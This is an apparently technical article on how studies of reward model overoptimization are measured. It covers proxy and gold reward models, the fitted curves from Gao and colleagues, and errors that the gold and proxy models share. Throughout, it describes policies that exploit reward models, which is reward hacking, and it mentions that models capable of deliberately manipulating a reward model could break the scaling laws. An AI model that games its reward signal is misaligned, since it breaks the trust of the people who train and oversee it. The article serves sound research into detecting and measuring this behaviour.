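# Measurement pitfalls in studies of how reward overoptimization scales

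## How an overoptimization scaling study works

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on feedback. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. At first the answers improve. If training goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the reward model only approximates what people want and training has begun to favor answers that it scores too highly. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

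Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model can score well on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

Practitioners had often encountered overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern for measuring it. The study examined how far one can optimize against a reward model before quality falls, and how that limit depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

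### From preference pairs to a reward model

An overoptimization scaling study starts with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two outputs, and a label marking the better output. Researchers train a reward model on many of these pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, and it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score r.

The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B as

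$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log P over the labels, where P is the probability the model assigns to a recorded label. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred output leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. A reward model that gives every output the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, on every pair.

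A reward model that guesses at random, giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, has a loss of about 0.693. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on new pairs was 0.686, hardly better than chance. With 8,000 comparisons, it was 0.655.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers can't compare scores from two reward models until the scores are on a common scale.

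### Two ways to optimize against the scores

The field calls the language model under optimization the policy. The reference policy is the same model before optimization starts.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four outputs to one prompt score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so best-of-4 returns the second. This method optimizes only by selecting outputs, without changing the policy's parameters, and a larger n means more optimization.

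In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

To plot quality against the amount of optimization, one needs a number for the amount. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the reference policy:

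$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how much more probable the optimized policy's outputs have become. For each output y that the optimized policy gives to a prompt x, divide its probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the optimized policy always gives one particular answer, which the reference policy gave once in a hundred tries, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

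For reinforcement learning, researchers estimate this average from samples. For best-of-n they use a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. (Whether KL divergence deserves to be the yardstick is a separate dispute.)

Gao and colleagues state their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, reasoning that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short version of a second argument for d, based on reward itself. If the rewards of outputs from the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a standard inequality limits the average gain of any policy at KL divergence K to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives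 σ√(2K), which is proportional to d. The bound is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats, so quadrupling the divergence only doubles it.

### The 2022 experiment, step by step

Studying overoptimization by asking people to judge the outputs at every stage is expensive. The differences are small, so each point on a curve needs many labels, and fitting a curve takes many points. One cheaper method, which Lambert describes from work by Bai and colleagues in 2022, splits a set of human preferences in half, trains a reward model on each half, then optimizes against one model and scores the outputs with the other. In Bai and colleagues' run, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples.

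Gao and colleagues went further and replaced people entirely with a fixed reward model, the gold reward model. Its scores defined which responses were better. A smaller model, the proxy reward model, learned from pairs labelled by the gold model, as an ordinary reward model learns from pairs labelled by people.

1. Start with a policy. The team took a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, with 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs, and fine-tuned it on answers that people had written to a broad range of instructions.
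2. Choose the gold model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for the InstructGPT project, which the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes. That project had collected human rankings of model outputs, so the gold model has a connection to human judgment, though an indirect one.
3. Label pairs. The policy wrote two outputs to the same prompt and the gold model scored both. The label always went to the output with the higher gold score, however narrow the lead. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10,000 aside for validation and used 90,000 for training.
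4. Train the proxies. These ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all on the same 90,000 comparisons. The team had trained two still smaller ones but left them out, since their accuracy was near chance and they fell off the trend.
5. Optimize the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n in one set of runs and by PPO in another.
6. Score the results with the gold model. The proxy has no further say here. The output of the whole exercise is a pair of curves for each proxy, its own score and the gold score, both plotted against d.

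Before comparing the two curves, the team put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, then divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. The proxies were trained on binary labels, which don't show how close each comparison was, so the team also rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's probabilities. After these adjustments, the proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score for the same policy.

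In one example from the paper, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy has 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner was a description of a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The proxy score cannot fall as the pool of candidates grows, because best-of-n selects on it. The gold score rises and falls, and a trend appears only after averaging over many prompts. The gold model is right only by stipulation, and here it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer.

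### The two fitted curves

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that this form fitted the gold reward R well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning they chose another:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both formulas are empirical. The team tried several and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. The coefficients α and β differ by method and by proxy.

In the best-of-n formula α is the initial slope, the gold reward that the first small unit of distance buys, and β sets how quickly further distance erodes that return. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for the sake of round numbers:

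| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve climbs steeply at first, and ten draws bring most of the possible gain. It then flattens, peaks at d = 2, and begins to fall slowly. Increasing n sixtyfold from 1,000 lowers gold reward by about 0.3, while the proxy score keeps rising throughout. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million draws, gold reward would return to its starting value. The region to the right of the peak is overoptimization in the strict sense, where more proxy reward means less gold reward.

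In general, the best-of-n peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β with α fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold score there. A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's position, not its height.

The reinforcement learning curve also rises and falls, but it has a longer tail. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At twice the peak distance, the gain in gold reward is zero for best-of-n but still 61% of its maximum for reinforcement learning, where it reaches zero only at 2.7 times the peak distance. The coefficient α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. It cannot be an initial slope, because the formula's slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near the origin.

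They also interpret the two coefficients. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for a high gold score and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in the gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never stops rising. This kind of noise can therefore explain why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy's own curve, but it cannot explain a peak in the gold score.

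The decline must come from something else. The paper's proposed explanation is that optimization moves the policy towards outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If so, β mostly reflects how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar outputs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it separately.

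### The findings of 2022

These are results for GPT-3-series models on one set of instruction prompts, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge:

- Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test of prediction: the team chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they later went to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).
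- Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning a single α served for all sizes and only β had to vary. In both cases β shrank as proxies grew.
- More training data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no comparably clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance.
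- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, since it started from a better place. The gold reward of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same proxy–gold gap. The comparison covers two policy sizes only.
- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to pass it.
- A KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy, worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The authors warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

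The second item has attracted the most practical interest because, if β falls predictably with proxy size, a developer could train a few small reward models and forecast how much a policy can be optimized against a large one before overoptimization begins.

Later work has found the same general shape elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline at high KL divergence for methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The 2022 design is also still in use. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. They reweighted the sampled outputs instead of running reinforcement learning. They leave tests with human preferences and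 actual policy training to future work, so a reward model still stands in for human judgment in their experiment.

### From a gold score to a claim about people

Suppose a developer wants to use such curves to decide how hard to optimize a much larger assistant. The experiment provides gold scores, but the developer needs to know how far optimization can go before it makes people like the assistant's answers less instead of more. Inferring this from gold scores requires several assumptions, and any one of them can be false even if the others hold.

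1. The gold score follows human preference, even on the strange outputs that heavy optimization turns up. Gao and colleagues call it the main limitation of their work that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.
2. The proxy and the gold model make different mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the gold score rises with length and the curve shows no harm.
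3. Proxies that learn from clean labels behave like proxies that learn from messy ones. The gold model in this experiment never contradicted itself. Human labellers do.
4. KL divergence measures optimization well enough that a value from one system means something in another.
5. The fitted curve puts the peak in the right place, including for runs whose data end before the peak or only just after it.
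6. The trend from 3 million to 3 billion parameters continues at the sizes the developer cares about.
7. The advantage of larger proxies comes from their size. The main runs held the data at 90,000 comparisons for every proxy, and a different amount might have produced a different trend.
8. The reward model stays fixed. Many developers collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain on them. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for that case by assuming that α and β stay constant from round to round, but they did not run the experiment.
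9. The larger assistant fails in the same way as the small ones did. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the authors caution that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

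## What a gold reward model measures

A gold curve shows what people would think of the optimized outputs only to the extent that the gold model's scores match human judgments, and the experiment does not test whether they do.

### The two residuals

Suppose that what people want from an answer fits on a single scale, which is already a generous assumption. For an output y to a prompt x, let p be the proxy score, g the gold score and h the score that the human objective would give, all on a common scale. The proxy's total error then splits in two:

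$$p - h = (p - g) + (g - h)$$

The first bracket is the proxy–gold residual. Its average over a policy's outputs is the proxy–gold gap, which the experiment measures directly. The second bracket is the gold–human residual, which the experiment cannot measure because h appears nowhere in the data.

The term "preference residual" comes from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a mathematical paper from Apple by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), where it is defined as the proxy reward minus the gold reward. In that paper, the gold reward is a score that perfectly captures a user's preferences, which is h. No learned model meets that definition, so anyone applying the paper's theorems to an experiment with a learned gold model has to read "residual" as the whole sum p − h.

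One of the paper's results shows when the unseen part matters. Let w be an output's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. For any score s, the average gain from optimization is a covariance over the reference policy's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}(s, w)$$

The gain is large if the outputs that became more probable are also the ones with a high s. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, where w is proportional to e^(p/λ), but the algebra works for best-of-n too. Writing h as g − (g − h) gives

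$$\text{gain in } h = \mathrm{Cov}(g, w) - \mathrm{Cov}(g - h,\, w)$$

The first term is the gold curve, and the second is an unobserved correction that depends less on the size of the gold model's errors than on which outputs they affect. If the errors are unrelated to which outputs the optimization favors, they cancel out and the gold curve is right on average. If the gold model overrates the same outputs that the optimization makes more common, the gold curve is too high, and the excess can grow as optimization continues.

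For an illustration, return to the invented best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, whose gold reward peaks at d = 2. Suppose the average gold–human residual also changes steadily with d:

| Change in gold–human residual per unit of d | Human objective peaks at d | Draws at that peak | Height of that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 148 | 1.00 |
| +0.25 | 1.5 | 25 | 0.56 |
| −0.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.56 |

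The gold curve is identical in all three rows. A developer who trusts it will stop at 148 draws and expect a gain of 1.00. In the second row, the real gain at that point is 0.50, which is close to the highest possible gain of 0.56 but only half of what the developer expected.

Errors also matter more as optimization gets stronger. If the proxy overrates one output by one point, the ideal policy at λ = 1 makes that output 2.7 times as probable, relative to the others, as it should be. The factor is 55 at λ = 0.25 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss in h. The limit is proportional to the typical size of the residual on the reference policy's outputs, so both parts of the residual can contribute. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the constant of proportionality can be 7 at λ = 1 and about 12,000 at λ = 0.25, so small errors on ordinary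 outputs guarantee very little about a heavily optimized policy.

### The case for a larger model as gold

The strongest reason to use a gold reward model instead of human raters is cost. Detecting a 60% preference for one policy over another, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 190 independent comparisons. A 55% preference takes about 780, and a 52% preference about 4,900. A scaling study needs that many comparisons at every point on every curve. A model can supply far more scores than a team of raters could. One set of experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) required scores from ten reward models on 1,280 outputs for each of 2,733 prompts, or about 35 million scores.

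This argument is sound, but it shows only that a gold model makes the experiment affordable, not that it makes the experiment accurate.

A frozen gold model always gives the same output the same score, so another laboratory can check the result. But the model's mistakes are also present in every measurement, whereas independent errors from different raters partly cancel out when a study averages over many raters. Collecting more gold scores narrows the error bars around the gold model's value, whether or not that value is right. Dense measurement also produces smooth curves. A smooth gold curve is evidence that the experiment has little sampling noise, but it would look just as smooth if the gold model were consistently wrong about long answers.

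It also helps for the gold model to be larger than the proxies. People's judgments are presumably more complicated than anything a small reward model can represent, and the gold model that stands in for them should be too. If a proxy could reproduce the gold model exactly, the proxy–gold residual would be zero and there would be no overoptimization to study.

Using a larger gold model is one way to get such a target, but it isn't necessary. The ten reward models in Wen and colleagues' main experiments all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and differed only in their training labels, yet some combinations of proxy and gold model produced clear declines in gold reward. Making the gold model larger also doesn't bring it closer to people. A 6-billion-parameter gold model may well capture patterns that a 3-billion-parameter proxy misses, but nothing in the setup makes the difference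 between the two resemble the difference between a model and a person.

### Gold scores on unfamiliar outputs

The weakest premise is that the gold model still scores optimized outputs accurately. Gao and colleagues suggest that optimization may move the policy away from the proxy's training data. But the gold model is also a neural network with its own training data, and the optimized outputs can be just as far from that data.

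When an odd output gets a high proxy score and a low gold score, the disagreement counts as the proxy's error by definition. A falling gold curve could mean that the outputs are getting worse, or that the gold model gives low scores to text unlike its training data, including text that people would like. The gold model can also score bad outputs too high, so a rising or flat curve can hide a real decline.

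Checking a gold model against human labels can miss errors in its scores. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, raters compare answers that show their reasoning only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within each pair, so adding a point to every reasoned answer and subtracting a point from every direct one changes no predicted label and leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model could therefore agree with every human label and still overrate reasoned answers by two points relative to direct ones. With λ = 0.5, a policy trained on those scores would have odds of giving a reasoned answer about 55 times higher than people's preferences justify.

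The paper makes this argument about proxies, but the argument applies to any model trained on comparisons, including gold models. Real networks carry over some of what they learn from one group of answers to another, so the offset between groups is unlikely to be arbitrary, but no label determines it. The paper predicts the same gap where raters compare helpful answers with helpful answers and refusals with refusals, or where they compare attempts that use a search tool only with other such attempts.

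Static accuracy, meaning agreement with labels on a fixed set of pairs, is the usual evidence that a reward model is good. Wen and colleagues measured how well it predicts the outcome of optimization. They used each of their ten reward models in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the attainable gold gain that optimizing against the proxy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy is informative, but proxies with about the same accuracy led to quite different results. Likewise, a gold model's accuracy on human labels probably does not settle how well it tracks human preferences under optimization.

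### The same outputs under two gold models

Wen and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that the choice of gold model can decide whether a study finds overoptimization. When they used one of their reward models as gold, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection got stronger, but when they used another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

The two gold models are named α = 0 and α = 0.15 for the share of training pairs whose labels the team flipped at random. This α is unrelated to the coefficient α in the fitted curves. The flips are nested, so two training sets with shares α₁ and α₂ of their labels flipped disagree on a share |α₁ − α₂| of the pairs. The two gold models were therefore trained on the same prompts and outputs, with the same labels on 85% of the pairs.

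The underlying data came from eight public preference datasets, some labelled by people and some by GPT-4. Filtering left 112,400 pairs, and the team set aside 7,052 of them for validation. The policy was Llama-3-instruct-8B, and all ten reward models also started from it.

This result is easier to interpret than it would be under Gao and colleagues' 2022 design. In their experiment the gold model labelled the proxies' training data, so replacing it would also have changed the proxies. Here the labels came from the datasets, with some flipped, and the gold model was not used in training. Best-of-n selects by proxy score alone, so for the eight proxies in both comparisons, switching the gold model changed the scores but not the selected outputs. The outputs therefore cannot have become worse in one comparison and stayed good in the other.

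The gold curve is flat under the model trained on clean labels, which could mean there was little overoptimization. Clean labels probably do bring that model closer to the judgments in the datasets. However, the curve would also be flat if the gold model and the proxies made the same mistakes, which is quite possible for models with the same starting point and nearly the same data. The decline under the α = 0.15 model, in turn, may partly reflect quirks that this model learned from its wrong labels. Wen and colleagues think that independent noise explains the flat curve and that more complex failures are involved in the decline, but they had no human ratings of the selected outputs to test this.

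Each noise level also had only one reward model, so some of the difference between the two gold models could come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than from the flipped labels. That would still be a problem for anyone using gold curves, because retraining the same gold model could change the finding.

### A learned judge of short stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applies the gold-model design to creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. Its reward models are generative, meaning that they read a prompt and two stories and write a verdict, A or B, rather than returning a number. The study compares answer-only judges, which write the verdict straight away, with thinking judges, which write out some reasoning first.

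The gold judge is itself an answer-only judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The team trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with both stories in a pair responding to the same prompt and the higher-voted one counted as better. Story order can sway a pairwise judge, so the training data contained every pair in both orders. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

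The 79% measures the judge's agreement with votes, and nobody had read the two stories side by side and chosen one. Votes also depend on when a story went up and how many people saw it, though the dataset, LitBench, filters for posting time, engagement and length to reduce this. Some of the 21% disagreement must be noise in the votes and some must be error in the judge, and the figure can't separate them. Most importantly, the figure describes stories written by people, while the study uses the same judge on stories written by language models trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a smaller judge.

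The team trained those smaller judges, the proxies, on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories labelled by the gold judge. The proxies have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The team trained the answer-only proxies to reproduce the gold verdict, and the thinking proxies by reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final verdict, so comparing the two kinds also involves comparing two training methods.

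The team then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using the proxies. At each step, the current policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the proxy judged them in both orders, and an update to the policy made the winning story more probable relative to the losing one. Every ten steps the team saved sample stories, and the gold judge compared stories from different stages and runs. The team used these comparisons to compute Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

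One run illustrates the proxy–gold residual. A policy with 4 billion parameters was trained on verdicts from a thinking judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating under that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating under the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. These changes imply that the proxy would pick the later stories about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would pick the earlier ones about 85% of the time. Given the evidence, Raychev and colleagues are right to describe this as a divergence between proxy and reference and to explicitly decline to call it a drop in quality as people would see it.

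The study's main result is that training with answer-only judges usually led to a higher peak gold rating, even though thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories. The answer-only judges led in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%, but the 95% intervals excluded zero in only five of the eight. The intervals also assume that the recorded comparisons are independent, and they don't include variation from retraining the same policies.

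We can't tell from the gold ratings alone whether answer-only judges train better policies or whether the gold judge, an answer-only model from the same family, shares preferences with the answer-only proxies that people don't have. Raychev and colleagues raise the second possibility. They suggest comparing the gold judge with the original 32-billion-parameter model, before its training on Reddit stories, but have not done so. If the two agreed more on late policy outputs than on human-written stories, that would suggest the gold judge's training has less effect on unfamiliar text.

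### The second judge

The team ran a small audit with a different judge, a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The audit covered two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and used stories from the stage of each run with the highest gold rating. For 40 prompts in each setting, the second judge compared a story from the answer-only run with one from the thinking run, using written criteria such as coherence and originality. The answer-only story won 42 of the 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%.

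Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which kind of judge is the better teacher. With 80 comparisons, the study could reliably detect only a preference of about 66% or more.

The audit is more informative about the gold judge. The gold ratings imply specific win rates for these pairings, and those are well above an even split:

| Size of the proxy judges | Answer-only lead in gold Elo | Implied win rate | Second judge |
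|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 135 | 69% | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| 14 billion | 269 | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) |

If the second judge had agreed with the gold judge, the answer-only runs should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons instead of 42. The gold leads are uncertain, though, and taking the low end of both intervals gives about 50 wins, which is barely consistent with the audit. The leads may also be inflated, because the team picked each run's best stage by gold rating. Even so, the most natural reading is that much of the answer-only advantage is specific to this gold judge.

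The second judge could also be wrong. It is another answer-only Qwen3 model, it used different criteria, it saw each pair in only one order, and nobody compared its verdicts on these stories with people's. When two judges disagree about the size of an effect, at least one must have a sizeable gold–human residual, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

Reading the stories also revealed repetition that the gold judge had no way to penalize. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only run's stories at its peak began with the same line. The judge compared two stories for one prompt at a time, so it couldn't detect repetition across prompts. A story with a stock opening can still be good, but someone who asked for a hundred stories would probably be dissatisfied if 94 of them opened with the same line.

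The formula g − h assigns an error to each output separately. If people care about variety, part of the human objective depends on the whole collection of outputs, and no score for single outputs can capture that part, however accurate the judge. Human raters who see one pair at a time would miss it too.

### Checkers, people and panels

For some tasks an exact checker can replace the gold model, such as an answer key for arithmetic or a set of tests that a program must pass. Checking takes almost no effort once someone has written the checker, and it stays reliable on strange outputs, because a sum is right or wrong however odd the working looks. But an output can pass the check without being what people wanted. A program that passes every test may be unreadable, or may work only on the tested inputs. The larger limitation is that stories, advice and summaries have no answer key, and learned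 reward models exist mainly because of tasks like these.

Human ratings are the older method. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a reward model and PPO to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, in a process that could be repeated with fresh human comparisons. People compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, so they could judge its new kinds of output as it changed, which a frozen gold model trained on older text does not offer.

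Gao and colleagues note that human labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Replacing the gold model with human raters removes the model's errors but leaves this difference between what people choose and what they want.

Measuring the whole curve with human judgments is also impractical. The 16 runs in Raychev and colleagues' main comparison have 47 recorded stages each, or 752 in all. Comparing every stage with the starting policy closely enough to detect a 55% preference would take nearly 590,000 human judgments.

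Collecting human ratings at a few well-chosen points is far cheaper. In the run described above, the gold ratings imply that the stories from step 320 should beat those from step 460 about 85% of the time. A few dozen human comparisons would be enough to distinguish this from an even split. They would show whether human readers also see the decline, though not where the peak is. A researcher could then use the gold model for the shape of the curve and spend the human budget on the reference policy, the gold peak and one stage well past it.

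The choice of test pairs also matters. Wen and colleagues built test sets from pairs of outputs with different gold ranks and checked which sets best predicted the results of optimization. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs matched a middling output with a poor one. For PPO, which pushed the policy further, they matched a top output with a middling one. Which model wrote the outputs mattered less. They tested proxies, but the lesson plausibly extends to gold models, which people should check in the range of quality that the optimized policy reaches.

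A panel of learned judges falls between the two in cost. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimizing against the average of m reward models falls short of the ideal result by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Their theorem concerns proxies, but averaging has the same effect on the scores of a gold panel. This requires the judges' errors to be independent and to average zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

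Averaging over more judges doesn't remove a bias they share. If every judge has the same bias b plus independent error with standard deviation σ, the typical error of a panel of m judges is √(b² + σ²/m). With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the typical error is 1.12 for one judge, 0.71 for four and 0.56 for sixteen. More judges can't bring it below 0.5. A panel drawn from one model family and trained on similar data may be expensive and still have an error close to that minimum.

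## Errors that the proxy and gold reward models share

The proxy and gold reward models in an overoptimization study can have the same bias. If both models err in the same direction, comparing their scores can't reveal the shared error.

### What the two models can have in common

Anything used to build both the proxy and gold reward models can lead them to make the same errors. The last column of this table describes the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, whose design later studies still use.

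| In common | How it makes errors coincide | In the 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Both models absorb the same associations, such as confident wording with correct answers | Probably, since all the models belong to the GPT-3 series |
| Model family | Similar networks tend to extend what they learned to strange text in similar ways | Yes |
| Preference data | Both fit the same accidents in the same comparisons | No, the proxies learned from new pairs |
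| Raters | Both learn the tastes and blind spots of the same people | Indirectly, through the gold model's labels |
| Prompts | Neither model learns about situations that the prompts leave out | Yes, instructions of the same broad kind |
| Validation items | A test with the same items and labels misses the same faults in both | Yes, the gold model labelled the validation pairs |
| Labels passed from gold to proxy | The proxy learns the gold model's errors as correct answers | Yes, every label |

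The last row defines the standard synthetic study, so every such study has at least that much sharing by construction. If the gold model overrates long answers, it will too often label the longer answer as better, and a proxy trained on those labels will learn to overrate length too. More training data would shrink the proxy–gold residual but leave the gold–human residual unchanged. Lambert notes in his lecture slides that a gold model used this way is also a proxy, so real systems will diverge somewhat differently.

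The design also fixes the prompts and the validation labels. It does not require the proxy and gold models to come from the same family, but researchers usually choose one family for convenience. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for both and reused a set of 1,000 validation pairs. Wen and colleagues did not pass labels from gold to proxy, but all ten of their reward models started from the same network.

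The language model that a reward model is built on affects its scores even when the preference data are held fixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama models with others built on Google's Gemma models and finds systematic differences in the values that their scores favor. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the base models gave to words before reward training. The differences also appeared in reward models that the researchers trained themselves, controlling the source and quantity of preference data. Two reward models built on the same base are therefore likely to share such biases.

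Models from different organizations can also be trained on the same preference data. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers had trained more than 200 models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of human preferences.

### A worked example

Suppose that h, the score an output would get under the human objective, varies across the reference policy's outputs with variance 1. The gold model adds an error c with variance 0.5. The proxy makes the same error and adds one of its own, e, also with variance 0.5:

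$$g = h + c, \qquad p = h + c + e$$

All three quantities are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of one another. The proxy's variance is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. For normal variables, the average of any score s among outputs with proxy score p is p times Cov(s, p)/Var(p), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid p] = \frac{1 + 0.5}{2}\,p = 0.75\,p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[h \mid p] = \frac{1}{2}\,p = 0.5\,p$$

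Selection that raises the proxy score by one point raises the gold score by 0.75 and the human objective by 0.5. The study records a loss of 0.25 points, while the real loss is 0.5. For best-of-n, the average scores of the selected outputs are:

| n | Proxy | Gold | Human objective | Measured gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
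| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 4.09 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 2.72 |

The study misses a share of the loss equal to the variance of c divided by the variance of the proxy's whole error, c + e. That share is a half here, and it grows as proxies improve. If a better proxy cuts the variance of e to 0.1, a one-point gain in proxy score brings 0.94 points of gold reward and 0.63 points of h. The study then records a loss of 0.06 when the real loss is 0.38. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would show no loss, although a third of every gain would still come from the shared error c. So when a study finds that larger or better-trained proxies leave a smaller gap between proxy and gold scores, part of the improvement may be closer agreement with the gold model's mistakes.

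Like the independent noise that Gao and colleagues considered, the normal errors in this toy case never make h fall, because half of any further gain in proxy score is real. For h to fall, the errors must grow faster than the real gains among the highest-scoring outputs.

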